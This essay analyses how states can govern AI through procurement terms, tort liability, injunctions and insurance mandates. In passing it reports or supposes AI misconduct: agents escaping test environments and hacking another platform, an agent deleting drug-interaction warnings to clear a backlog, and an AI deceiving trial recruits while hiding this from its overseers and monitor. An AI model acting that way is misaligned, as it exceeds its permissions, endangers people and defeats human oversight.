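It is unclear what the departments recommended in July, because they were to report to the governor and the order didn't require anyone to publish the result. NationGraph's *California's AI procurement clock ran out and the RFPs started pouring in* (2026), a company blog post, reports that the departments set certification standards, but it cites no document. Its main evidence is that California public bodies issued nine AI-related requests for bids in the 30 days to 27 August, about three times the monthly average. Several came from local bodies, such as the San Diego police and the Alameda housing authority, whereas the order covers state contracting. Public bodies also issued 17 such requests in July 2025, long before the order.

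The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Governor Newsom signed in September, lists in its preamble the guidelines and reports that his 2023 AI order produced. For Executive Order N-5-26, the preamble repeats the original instruction but mentions no results. A company selling AI to California today probably doesn't have to certify anything new.

If the state adopts the certifications, they will cover some alignment-relevant risks. The order focuses mainly on misuse. Officials could also read "human autonomy" to cover a chatbot that manipulates its users. But the order doesn't mention loss of control, biological or cyber attacks, or a developer's internal use of its models. It also doesn't call for testing before use, incident reports or notice when a vendor changes its model. Since the list of subjects is open-ended, the departments could add all of these without a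 new order.

California has instead taken up loss of control by proposing changes to its statutes. The September order sought advice on reporting such incidents and on a "kill switch" for frontier models, and *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced the resulting recommendations in November. The state could still use purchasing to support that work, for example by buying only from vendors whose safety claims have been checked by an independent verification organization, a private body that the state certifies to assess AI.

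### Connecticut and Ontario

A 2023 Connecticut statute bars state agencies from starting to use an AI system until they have assessed whether it would cause unlawful discrimination or disparate impact. It also requires the state to publish a yearly inventory of its systems. The assessment creates a checkpoint between buying a system and using it, which California's order does not. But it tests only for discrimination and disparate impact, so an AI agent that handles claims could pass even if it wrongly rejected applicants of every race and sex at the same rate.

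Ontario's Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024 covers public bodies including hospitals, universities and municipalities. It provides for them to disclose their use of AI, manage its risks and have a person oversee it, whether they built the system or bought it. Most of the detail depends on regulations, and the AI duties did not take effect with the Act's first provisions in January 2025. A separate Ontario directive has required AI risk assessments since December 2024, but it applies only to ministries and provincial agencies. A hospital that bought a diagnostic system would fall under the Act but not the directive, so the unfinished part of the Act matters most for preventing unsafe delegation of medical judgement.

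### What a state may demand as a buyer

In American law, a state that buys or sells like a private company is a "market participant". The dormant Commerce Clause doesn't apply to a state in that role, and courts are more reluctant to find that federal law overrides its decisions. Four Supreme Court cases show how far this freedom extends.

In *Building & Construction Trades Council v. Associated Builders* (1993), known as Boston Harbor, a Massachusetts agency cleaning up the harbour wanted to prevent strikes, so it required every contractor on the project to accept an agreement with the construction unions. Non-union contractors argued that federal labour law forbade this. The Court upheld the requirement because it applied to one project and because a private owner could have made the same demand.

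Wisconsin lost a similar dispute in *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986). The state refused to buy from companies that had broken federal labour law three times in five years, whatever they were selling. The Court concluded that Wisconsin was punishing labour violations, a role Congress had left to a federal board, and that the state could not do this even through its own purchasing.

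In *South-Central Timber v. Wunnicke* (1984), Alaska sold timber from its own land on condition that buyers process it in Alaska before shipping it out. Four justices reasoned that a state can set terms in the market it has joined, but can't use its position there to control what happens in another market afterwards. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), Massachusetts had restricted its purchases from companies that did business in Burma. The Court struck the law down because it interfered with the control Congress had given the president over sanctions on Burma.

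The labour department's demands on its claims agent are close to Boston Harbor because they concern the product the department is buying and the work that product will do. If the state refused to buy even a spreadsheet from any company that lets unreleased models write their own training code, that would look much more like Gould, since the state would be using its purchases to change laboratory practices that have nothing to do with the spreadsheet.

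A condition between these two might survive. The labour department could ask the vendor to show that AI agents working inside the company cannot alter the model the department is buying or read its claimants' records. This concerns the vendor's internal use of AI, but any careful customer would have the same reason to ask.

Federal statutes preempted the state boycotts in Gould and Crosby, but Congress has not yet passed a statute on AI safety. Until it does, the main legal obstacle to even a broad boycott would be the dormant Commerce Clause, and a boycott that treated companies from every state alike might survive that challenge. If Congress puts a federal agency in charge of AI safety, developers will argue that an exemption for state purchasing doesn't cover a boycott meant to regulate them.

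One part of Executive Order N-5-26 comes close to using purchasing to regulate companies. It calls for recommendations on keeping the state from contracting with companies that a court has found to have unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties. Wisconsin also excluded companies for past violations. California's policy would be easier to defend legally if it excluded only companies whose violations gave the state reason to worry about the contract in question, such as a record of selling customers' data.

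### How much a state's business is worth

A developer will accept a condition only if the state's business is worth more than the condition costs. California has roughly 250,000 state employees outside its public universities. If the state bought each of them a $60-a-month AI subscription from the same developer, it would spend $180 million a year (250,000 × $60 × 12). Anthropic reported in April 2026 that its revenue was running at more than $30 billion a year. That revenue has probably grown since, so the shares below are more likely too high than too low.

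| Buyers | Employees | Spending per year | Share of $30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's state agencies | 250,000 | $180 million | 0.6% |
| All state and local government in California | 2.3 million | $1.7 billion | 5.5% |
| All state and local government in the US | 20 million | $14.4 billion | 48% |

In most respects, the assumptions overstate what a state would spend. Many state employees patrol highways or clear snow and have little use for a subscription, and a large buyer would get a discount. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their products to federal agencies for a dollar. AI agents that process claims all day could cost far more than a subscription, but even triple California's bill would be less than 2 percent of the developer's revenue.

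For $180 million a year, a developer would readily run extra tests, keep logs or answer a long questionnaire, but it probably wouldn't delay a new model. Its revenue at this rate is $2.5 billion a month, so if a month's delay cost it just a tenth of that, the $250 million loss would exceed the value of the entire contract. California can therefore use its contracts to get better documentation, but it is unlikely to slow a race between developers by threatening to buy from someone else.

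States can influence smaller companies more easily. The same contract would equal 36 percent of the revenue of a company earning $500 million, and a single state might be the largest customer of a firm that sells only benefits software. Many of the systems that decide claims or flag fraud come from companies like these, which build on another developer's model. They can change how their product uses the model but have little say in how the developer trained it.

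### Shared terms and a single product

A state's purchasing terms might have influence beyond its own budget if other governments used them too. Since 29 June 2026, state and local agencies in California have been able to buy AI office tools under contracts that the state has already negotiated, according to the California Department of Technology's *New Statewide IT Shared Services (SITeS) Contracts* (2026). Through such contracts, a small town with no AI lawyer could get the same safety clause as a state department.

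But these contracts are for low-risk work such as drafting, translation and scheduling, so they spread good terms to the uses that pose the least danger. The California Department of Technology's *New Statewide Integrated Technology IT Shared Services (SITeS) Contract Process* also encourages local governments to assess the risk before using the contracts, but doesn't require it.

Governments can also cooperate across state lines. NASPO ValuePoint, a purchasing cooperative run by state officials, lets many states buy under a contract that one of them has negotiated. The GovAI Coalition, which the city of San José started in 2023, publishes a model vendor agreement and AI fact sheet for public agencies. The last row of the table shows how much money such cooperation could in principle involve. To use that money as leverage, the states would all have to be willing to refuse to buy from the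 same vendor over the same clause, but they disagree on what AI policy should be.

Developers may also apply one state's terms to all their customers because a single product is cheaper to maintain. Pillsbury's *California Executive Order N-5-26* argues that California's standard terms will shape vendors' AI policies across the country. A small order can help establish a safer product. In the 1980s, for example, the federal government ordered about 5,000 Ford Tempos with driver's airbags when hardly any cars on sale had them.

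Whether a state's requirements change what other customers get depends on what the state asks for. If it wants a model that is less likely to flatter users, the developer has to change the training, and might give every customer the improved model. If it wants longer logs or a human approval step, the developer can add these to the government version alone. OpenAI already separates the model from the service to some extent, offering government users the same models as other customers through a separately authorised service. Kelley (2026), in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*, reported that its GPT-5.6 models became available for government work through a version of ChatGPT Enterprise authorised under the federal security programme.

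Kelley also noted that one of those models had been involved in an autonomous cyberattack weeks earlier. The models evidently remained available to government buyers despite the incident.

State and federal buyers can also make conflicting demands of the same product. Morgan Lewis' *California Executive Order Expands AI Oversight Through State Procurement* (2026) warns that vendors may face different state and federal terms. Under a 2025 executive order, federal agencies must seek language models that are "ideologically neutral", while California wants attestations about harmful bias. A developer might satisfy both with one model, or it might sell two versions, in which case California's terms would affect only the version sold to the state.

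### Where purchasing conditions fail

Many attestations go unchecked. When a California state agency buys AI under the shared contracts, it decides for itself whether its planned use is low-risk. If it classifies the use as low-risk, it keeps the assessment in its own files and doesn't send it to the Department of Technology. High-risk uses require a consultation, but the department learns of them only if the agency classifies them correctly.

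In 2025 California officials reported that the state used no high-risk automated systems for important decisions about people. A year later they admitted that it did, including systems they had failed to report, according to CalMatters' *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026). A state that can't list its own systems is unlikely to catch a vendor's misleading answer about one of them. Many new state AI leadership posts also lack staff, funding and authority, according to a survey by the association of state chief information officers described in StateScoop's *As states move quickly to govern AI, dedicated oversight remains a challenge* (2026).

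Under California's False Claims Act, a company that knowingly makes a false attestation to get paid by the state can owe three times the state's losses, and an employee who exposes the fraud can share in the money recovered. An attestation can lead to this liability only if it is specific enough to be false. A promise to report every unauthorised action within 72 hours is much easier to test against the company's own records than "We maintain appropriate safeguards", which is almost impossible to disprove.

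Dependence on one vendor weakens a state's bargaining position after it signs a contract. After three years, a labour department may have built its forms, training and case files around one company's agent, and the employees who knew how to process claims by hand may have left. If the vendor then replaces the model without notice, the department can threaten to terminate the contract, but both sides know that doing so would delay benefits for thousands of people. Short contracts and regular drills without the agent would make the threat more believable, though they would also use up some of the savings that justified buying the agent.

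None of this helps with a model the state doesn't buy. A developer can supply California with an older, well-tested system and let a more powerful one run experiments in its own laboratory. If the state made supervision of the laboratory model a condition of buying the older one, it would face the problem in Gould. The developer could also decline the contract and lose about half a percent of its revenue.

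## Liability in state courts

Tort law applies to developers whether or not they want state contracts, and a jury can award more than such a contract is worth. Any injured person can sue without waiting for an official to notice the problem, but no one can sue for damages until an injury has occurred.

### One injury, from duty to damages

Suppose a pharmacy uses an AI agent to handle repeat prescriptions. The agent doubles a man's dose of blood thinner, and he has a brain haemorrhage that leaves him unable to work. His care and lost wages will come to $10 million. He could sue the pharmacy, the software firm that built the agent, and the developer that trained the underlying model.

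To win a negligence claim, an injured person must first show that the defendant owed him a duty of care. Companies generally owe this duty to people whom their carelessness could foreseeably injure. A pharmacy clearly owes it to its customers, but the developer of an AI model the pharmacy uses may argue that it sells a general-purpose model and did not know of the pharmacy.

He must then prove a breach, meaning that the defendant was less careful than a reasonable company would have been. If no pharmacist looked at changed doses, a court would probably find that the pharmacy was careless. Breach is harder to prove against the developer. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, explains in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* that the plaintiff has to name a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and that under current law "don't build the system" doesn't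 count. If nobody knows how to make a model fully reliable, a developer that does what its competitors do may not be negligent.

Under product liability law in most states, the seller of a defective product is strictly liable, which means that the injured person need not prove that the seller was careless. The defect can lie in how a particular item was made, in its design, or in its warnings. To prove a design defect in many states, a plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm, which brings back much of the negligence inquiry. In California, by contrast, once plaintiffs show that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

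This test is hard to apply to language models because no programmer wrote the harmful output. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei's admission that developers don't know, at a precise level, why a model chooses one word over another. But the man's lawyers could, without explaining the model, propose that ordinary software block any large dose change until a pharmacist approves it. That would fix the software firm's product without changing the developer's training.

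The man must then prove causation. He has to show that he would not have been injured without the breach or defect, and that it is connected closely enough to the injury for the law to hold the defendant responsible. The companies might point out that he was also taking aspirin, or that the pharmacist who handed him the bottle should have read the label. Juries in most states can divide the blame by percentage. If he wins, he gets compensatory damages for his losses. Additional punitive damages usually require malice or recklessness.

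A separate kind of strict liability covers "abnormally dangerous" activities and doesn't require a defective product. The activity must be uncommon and carry a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone is careful. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger. Refilling prescriptions with software probably doesn't qualify, but training a model with dangerous and unpredictable abilities might.

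### Misuse and unprompted acts

Now suppose the man's nephew, who wants to inherit, tells the agent that a doctor has ordered the higher dose. The nephew is liable but probably can't pay, so the lawyers will seek damages from the companies. Courts often treat a deliberate crime as breaking the chain of causation, unless the defendant was careless because its conduct created the risk of that crime. An agent that takes dosing instructions from strangers creates that risk, so the software firm could still be liable.

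It is harder to say what crimes the maker of a general chatbot should foresee. In a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Other plaintiffs allege that OpenAI did know enough, in complaints described by Edelson PC (2026), a law firm that sues AI companies. They say the company did nothing when another shooter opened a second account and continued the same conversations. If courts tie the duty to what a company knows, a developer that monitors its users closely takes on more legal risk than one that doesn't. Courts can avoid this by basing the duty on what the developer should have known. The White House's proposal to stop states penalising developers for others' misuse could end many such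 claims.

In another version, the pharmacy tells the agent to clear a backlog, and the agent does it by deleting drug-interaction warnings from patients' files. California's AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, bars the companies from arguing in their defence that the software made its own decision. The law covers anyone who developed, modified or used the AI. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, although a developer whose own published tests show models evading restrictions will have trouble calling such behaviour unforeseeable.

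An AI system's unprompted act may give nobody a strong tort claim if it causes no physical injury, even when it is a clear warning about loss of control. According to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments in July 2026 and hacked another company's platform, and OpenAI found out days later. The hacked company would struggle to recover its costs in negligence, because American courts usually refuse damages for purely financial loss that carelessness causes to a stranger. Claims for trespass to a computer generally require intent.

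### What courts have decided

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because its chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. Jake Moffatt asked about the fares after a grandmother's death, and the chatbot replied that customers could claim the discount after travelling. A page it linked to gave the opposite rule. Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 plus interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned only the deployer. A Canadian who sued a developer would usually have to prove negligence, because most common-law provinces have no strict product liability.

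In August 2025 a federal jury applying Florida law found Tesla partly liable for a fatal 2019 crash in Key Largo. The driver had dropped his phone and looked down for it while his Model S was running on Autopilot. The car went through a junction and hit two people standing by a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. The jury put two-thirds of the blame on the driver and one-third on Tesla. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensatory damages was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026 the judge refused to overturn the verdict, which Tesla had said it would appeal.

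Tesla mainly argued that the driver had caused the crash by not watching the road. The plaintiffs answered that Tesla had encouraged drivers to trust the system too much and let them use it on roads it was not designed for. The verdict matters for automation bias generally because a company that can foresee people relying too heavily on its software may have to pay when they do, even if they were careless themselves.

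*Garcia v. Character Technologies* tested whether product liability applies to a chatbot. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024 after becoming attached to a character on the company's app. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. Goldman calls this distinction illusory in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, because nobody can discuss what is wrong with the app without discussing its messages to users. His objection is stronger for claims about a chatbot's flattery than for claims about missing age checks.

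The judge also let Garcia pursue Google as the maker of a component, since she alleged that Google had built the original model and helped integrate it into the app. Goldman worries that this could make any company that licenses out a model strictly liable for other firms' products. The decision on Google was the most important part of the ruling for a state that wants to change developers' decisions. But the judge decided only that the allegations, if true, were enough for the case to continue, and denied a request for an early appeal. The parties settled in January 2026, so no jury or appeals court will decide these points in Garcia's case.

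*Raine v. OpenAI* may get further. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, sued that August. MLex's *California litigation over chatbot safety* lists claims of strict liability and negligence for defective design and failure to warn, as well as wrongful death and unfair competition. According to Fortune (2025), the parents allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious Adam's conversations with ChatGPT had become but did not end them. OpenAI has denied causing the death and said that ChatGPT was misused in breach of its terms.

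In February 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated Raine with about a dozen similar cases. By July there were roughly two dozen, and plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50 (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). The families' cases were still pending on 1 December, when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026) appeared. A developer can't learn much from litigation this slow about the model it is building now. OpenAI has released many models since the one Adam Raine used.

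Eight state attorneys general also filed separate suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the main charge as making unfounded claims of safety. The states also cite sycophantic models as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users, and Iowa has a separate count about the testing of autonomous agents. Because consumer-protection law generally lets a state sue over deception without proving that it caused a particular injury, these cases avoid some of the difficulties that the families face. The Iowa count could also let a court examine conduct inside a developer's laboratory.

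### Section 230 and free speech

Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for their users' posts, is harder for a chatbot's maker to invoke than for a social network, because the maker's own model composes the answer. Under the statute, anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating information counts as a provider of it. At a 2023 Supreme Court hearing, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated content might fall outside the protection for this reason. The defence would be strongest where a chatbot only quotes a website and weakest where it writes the text itself, as when it drafts a suicide note.

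Plaintiffs can also try to avoid section 230 by attacking a product's design instead of its content, which has sometimes worked against social media companies. *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss* (Atkins, 2025) reports that in November 2025 a California judge rejected the companies' section 230 defence and sent three cases to trial. An AI company would have a weaker defence than those companies, whose users wrote most of the content.

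Character Technologies sought to have Garcia's suit dismissed under the First Amendment, arguing that users have a right to receive what its chatbot produces. The judge let the company assert its users' rights but was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the output was speech. Goldman thinks that refusal was plainly wrong, because putting words together is speech. Even if he is right, speech can lose its protection. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, noted that some states make it a crime to tell somebody to commit suicide.

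### How much the threat of damages deters

A developer that faces a harm *H* with probability *p*, and has assets *A*, can expect to pay at most

*p* × (the smaller of *H* and *A*).

Suppose a developer with $100 billion in assets has a 1 percent chance each year of causing the $10 million pharmacy injury and a 0.1 percent chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. These probabilities are only illustrative.

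| | Pharmacy injury | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | $10 million | $10 trillion |
| Probability per year | 1% | 0.1% |
| Expected harm | $100,000 | $10 billion |
| Most the developer can expect to pay | $100,000 | $100 million |
| Share of expected harm | 100% | 1% |

The first column fits the theory of deterrence, because the developer would spend up to $100,000 a year to prevent the injury, which is what prevention is worth. It would spend less if injured people often lost in court or never sued. In the second column, a precaution costing $1 billion a year would save the public ten times that amount but save the developer only $100 million in expected damages, because the developer pays nothing for harm beyond the amount that would bankrupt it. Even a developer with $1 trillion in assets would expect to pay only a tenth of the harm.

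The economist Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that people who can't pay for all the harm they might do take too little care, engage too much in risky activities, and have less reason to buy insurance. One response is to require them to buy it.

Shavell also found that negligence can sometimes work better than strict liability in this situation. Suppose a $50 million precaution would cut the yearly risk of catastrophe from 0.1 to 0.06 percent. Under strict liability, the precaution would save the developer only $40 million in expected damages (0.04 percent of $100 billion), so the developer would skip it, even though it would save the public $4 billion. Under negligence, a developer that took the precaution would owe nothing if the disaster happened anyway. Taking it would therefore save the developer the full $100 million in expected damages (0.1 percent of $100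 billion), which is more than the precaution costs. But this works only if the court knows that the precaution existed and that a reasonable company would have taken it, which plaintiffs struggle to prove about AI.

### Punishing near misses

Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes making developers pay for the risk of catastrophe before one happens. Courts would impose strict liability for some AI harms by treating the training and deployment of unpredictable, uncontrollable systems as abnormally dangerous. They would also award punitive damages when a system caused a small harm in a way that suggested it could have caused a huge one.

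In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) gives an example of an AI system running a clinical trial. It can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining, and hides this from its human overseers and the AI that monitors it. The drug injures 100 participants, who lose $100,000 each. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent risk of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk was $2 billion, which would be divided among the participants as punitive damages of $20 million each.

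Even $2 billion may be too little to fully deter developers. If only one in ten equally dangerous deployments led to a successful suit, a developer would expect to pay $200 million for each $2 billion of risk. Full deterrence would then require punitive damages of $20 billion per successful suit.

Proof is difficult because jurors must estimate the risk of a disaster that did not happen. Weil replies that regulators also have to estimate risks, at least implicitly, and that they do so before a failure has revealed anything about the system. This reply is only partly convincing, because a regulator can require two people to approve a dangerous action without deciding whether the risk is 0.2 or 0.02 percent. That difference would change a jury's award from $2 billion to $200 million, and experts' estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe differ by much more than a factor of ten.

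Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who see tort law as a supplement to regulation, worry that strict liability could hinder innovation, because a developer would pay for all the harm its models do while keeping only part of their benefit to society. Weil proposes subsidising the benefits directly instead of letting companies impose risks on others. He also argues that strict liability encourages developers to look for new safety methods, whereas negligence requires them only to use established ones.

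Liability can also discourage useful precautions. *Litigating Catastrophe*, a California Law Review note, examines suits over wildfires. The US Forest Service is more exposed to suits when it sets a small controlled fire than when it fights a large one, even though controlled fires remove the fuel that makes large ones destructive. A developer that releases a model to a few hundred users to find its faults might be in a similar position. Weil accepts that companies might learn to eliminate small, embarrassing failures without doing much about catastrophic risk. He would therefore award punitive damages for a small harm only to the extent that the best precautions against it would also have reduced the catastrophic risk.

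The constitutional objection is harder to answer. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards more than nine times the compensatory damages would satisfy due process. Weil's example has a ratio of 200 to 1. He points out that some precedents allow high multiples. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of actual harm, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm. But that potential harm would have fallen largely on the party that sued. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court held that a jury may not punish a defendant for injuring people outside the case, and nearly all of the trillion dollars of harm in Weil's example would fall on such people.

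A state legislature could remove the requirement of malice or recklessness, but it can't change the federal Constitution. It could try making the $2 billion a civil penalty payable to the state, although the company would then argue that this was an excessive fine.

Weil also acknowledges that his scheme fails if dangerous systems rarely cause small harms before large ones, and that it can't address some effects of competition. For example, if one company's open model helps a Chinese laboratory catch up, and a third company cuts its testing in response, no court would hold the first company liable for the accident that follows.

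### The suit to stop frontier development

Four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco on 12 November 2026. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The law lets private plaintiffs get injunctions and restitution but not damages, so the judgment-proof problem doesn't arise.

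Much of the plaintiffs' evidence comes from the defendants. The plaintiffs cite the July escape, Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that AI will go "really, really badly", and an Anthropic filing with securities regulators which warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident. Anthropic will find it awkward to deny in court a danger it has disclosed to investors.

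The plaintiffs will find it harder to show that the law entitles them to sue. In 2004 California voters limited private suits under this statute to plaintiffs who have lost money or property because of the challenged practice. In 2023 the state's Supreme Court decided that an organisation can meet this test by diverting staff time to counter a practice that threatens its mission. The nonprofits may be able to show that they did this, as long as the work went beyond preparing for the lawsuit.

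The plaintiffs also need to identify an unlawful or unfair practice. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the complaint alleges five unlawful practices, including recursive self-improvement and the development of artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. An "unlawful" practice has to break another law, and no California statute bans either of these. The companies will surely add that the legislature considered frontier AI in SB 53 and chose to require transparency instead of a halt. The plaintiffs can answer that SB 53 doesn't declare development safe or lawful, and that a practice can be unfair even if no other law forbids it.

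Courts can sometimes stop a danger before it causes harm. California's statute lets courts issue an injunction against anyone who "proposes to engage" in unfair competition. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order to close a chemical-waste landfill above an abandoned mine and remove the waste, because a serious injury was highly probable. In April 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered that an alleged stalker's ChatGPT account stay blocked after his former girlfriend said he would use it to plan violence, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

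Those orders dealt with a particular site and a particular man. People who feared that the Large Hadron Collider would destroy the Earth also went to court, and in 2010 a federal appeals court dismissed their fear as speculative. The AI plaintiffs have a much stronger case, since agents have already escaped and the developers take the risk seriously. But evidence that agents hack websites doesn't establish the probability of a catastrophe. That evidence more directly supports a narrower order, such as one barring tests of autonomous agents on internet-connected machines until the developer shows that it can contain them.

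A judge would also have to decide what counts as a new model, and then supervise some of the world's largest companies. California courts can refuse an injunction that would involve them in complex economic policy. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*, published two months before the suit, reported lawyers' doubts that anyone could stop an AI disaster with a lawsuit. A complete freeze looks unlikely. If a court ordered one, the order would bind five leading competitors at once, so none would lose customers to the other four by slowing down, but developers in China could continue.

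No defendant had responded and no court had ruled by 13 November. The suit could produce useful evidence even if it fails, provided it lasts long enough for the plaintiffs to demand internal documents.

### Bills to expand or limit liability

State legislators have tried to move liability in both directions.

| Bill | Effect | Fate |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 316 (2025) | Bars the defence that an AI caused the harm autonomously | In force since January 2026 |
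| California SB 243 (2025) | Lets people injured by violations of its companion-chatbot rules sue for at least $1,000 per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| Rhode Island S 358 (2025) | Would have made developers strictly liable for some injuries to people who were not using the model | Held in committee for further study |
| Texas HB 149 (2025) | Gives companies a defence to the state's AI penalties when somebody else misuses their system | In force since January 2026 |
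| California SB 813 (2025) | Offered developers of certified models a defence in injury suits | Did not pass in 2025 |
| Illinois SB 3444 (2026) | Would have shielded frontier developers from liability for catastrophes under certain conditions | Not enacted |

Rhode Island's bill came closest to Weil's proposal. It would have made even a careful developer liable when its model did something that would be a tort if a human had done it. Plaintiffs would not have had to prove breach, but the bill did not include punitive damages for near misses. A developer with $100 billion would still have expected to pay at most 1 percent of the cost of the $10 trillion catastrophe.

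Illinois's SB 3444, which OpenAI supported and Anthropic opposed, would by contrast have limited developers' liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused at least $1 billion in property damage. A developer would have escaped liability if it had published its safety policies and had not caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. For a developer that met these conditions, even a negligent one, the $100 million in the table would have fallen to zero, while the $100,000 for the pharmacy injury would have stayed the same. Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which requires outside audits.

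## Insurance requirements

Damages deter a company only up to the amount it can pay. One remedy is to make the company buy liability insurance before it starts a risky activity, as Massachusetts has required of drivers since 1927. The insurer then loses money if the company causes harm, so it has a reason to examine the company's work while there is still time to change it.

### State authority over insurance

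In *United States v. South-Eastern Underwriters* (1944), the Supreme Court held that selling insurance across state lines is interstate commerce, which exposed the whole industry to federal regulation. Congress responded in 1945 with the McCarran-Ferguson Act, which left insurance regulation largely to the states. Under the Act, a federal statute overrides a state law regulating "the business of insurance" only if the federal statute specifically concerns insurance. The *Statement from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners on AI Executive Order* urged the Trump administration to reconsider its order or at least affirm that states regulate AI in insurance.

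The Act might not protect an insurance requirement for AI developers. It covers rules about policies and how insurers treat policyholders, whereas a law requiring a developer to buy a policy mainly regulates the developer. The FRONTIER Act would override state disclosure, audit and reporting rules on catastrophic risk. A requirement only to buy insurance isn't obviously any of these, but a requirement to let the insurer inspect a laboratory might count as an audit rule.

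A legislature decides who must carry insurance and how much, and the insurance commissioner controls much of the rest. Insurers file their policy wording, including any exclusions, with the commissioner, who can reject it. Commissioners also make insurers hold enough capital to pay claims, and can require them to report premiums and losses. These powers are weakest over "surplus lines" insurers, which cover unusual risks that ordinary insurers turn down. Surplus lines insurers mostly don't have to file their wording. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Trout, who works for a start-up that sells AI insurance, expects several surplus lines insurers to compete for the business if a government makes many AI companies buy modest cover.

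Canadian provinces regulate insurance contracts, while a federal office supervises the solvency of most large insurers. Some provinces also provide insurance through public corporations, which sell drivers their mandatory basic cover in British Columbia, Manitoba and Saskatchewan. Quebec's public insurer compensates people injured on the road. A public auto insurer receives nearly every injury claim in its province and keeps the savings when crashes become rarer. British Columbia's insurer has long helped municipalities pay for safer junctions.

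### How an insurer could make a company safer

Suppose a state requires a company that runs delivery robots on city sidewalks to carry $5 million in insurance, and the company has only $1 million in assets. Before offering a policy, the insurer sends an engineer to read the collision logs and watch a robot brake for a mannequin in the rain. The insurer sets the premium based on what she finds. It can also attach conditions, such as keeping a remote operator on duty whenever the robots are out, and send her back in the summer to check. If the company won't agree, the insurer can refuse to cover it, and the company can't run its robots on the sidewalks.

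The engineer puts the chance of a $5 million injury at 2 percent a year, so the expected annual loss is $100,000 (0.02 × $5 million). The insurer adds 25 percent for its costs and profit and charges $125,000. A second, independent braking system would cost the company $40,000 a year and cut the chance of the injury to 1 percent.

| | Yearly cost of accidents or premiums without the second brake | With it | Company's saving |
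|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $20,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Premium based on the robots' safety | $125,000 | $62,500 | $62,500 |
| Premium based on the company's revenue | $125,000 | $125,000 | $0 |

Without insurance, the company can lose no more than its $1 million, so the brake saves it only $10,000 a year in expected damages and isn't worth buying. If the insurer lowers the premium for having the brake, the company saves $62,500 and buys it. But if the insurer bases the premium only on revenue, the company loses even its small incentive to buy the brake. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay for the harm.

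Even a crude premium makes a company's robots more expensive to run. If the premium rises with the size of the fleet, the company will probably run fewer robots. Trout thinks this effect could be valuable in AI, where competition may lead companies to deploy too much too soon.

### California's $5 million rule

California already has a requirement like this for autonomous vehicles. Under a 2012 statute, a manufacturer must show that it can pay $5 million in damages before it tests on public roads, and must still be able to pay that amount when it deploys vehicles to the public. An ordinary California driver needs only $60,000 in coverage for injuries from one crash. The manufacturer, which also needs a permit, can buy an insurance policy or a surety bond, in which another company guarantees payment, or prove that it has the money itself.

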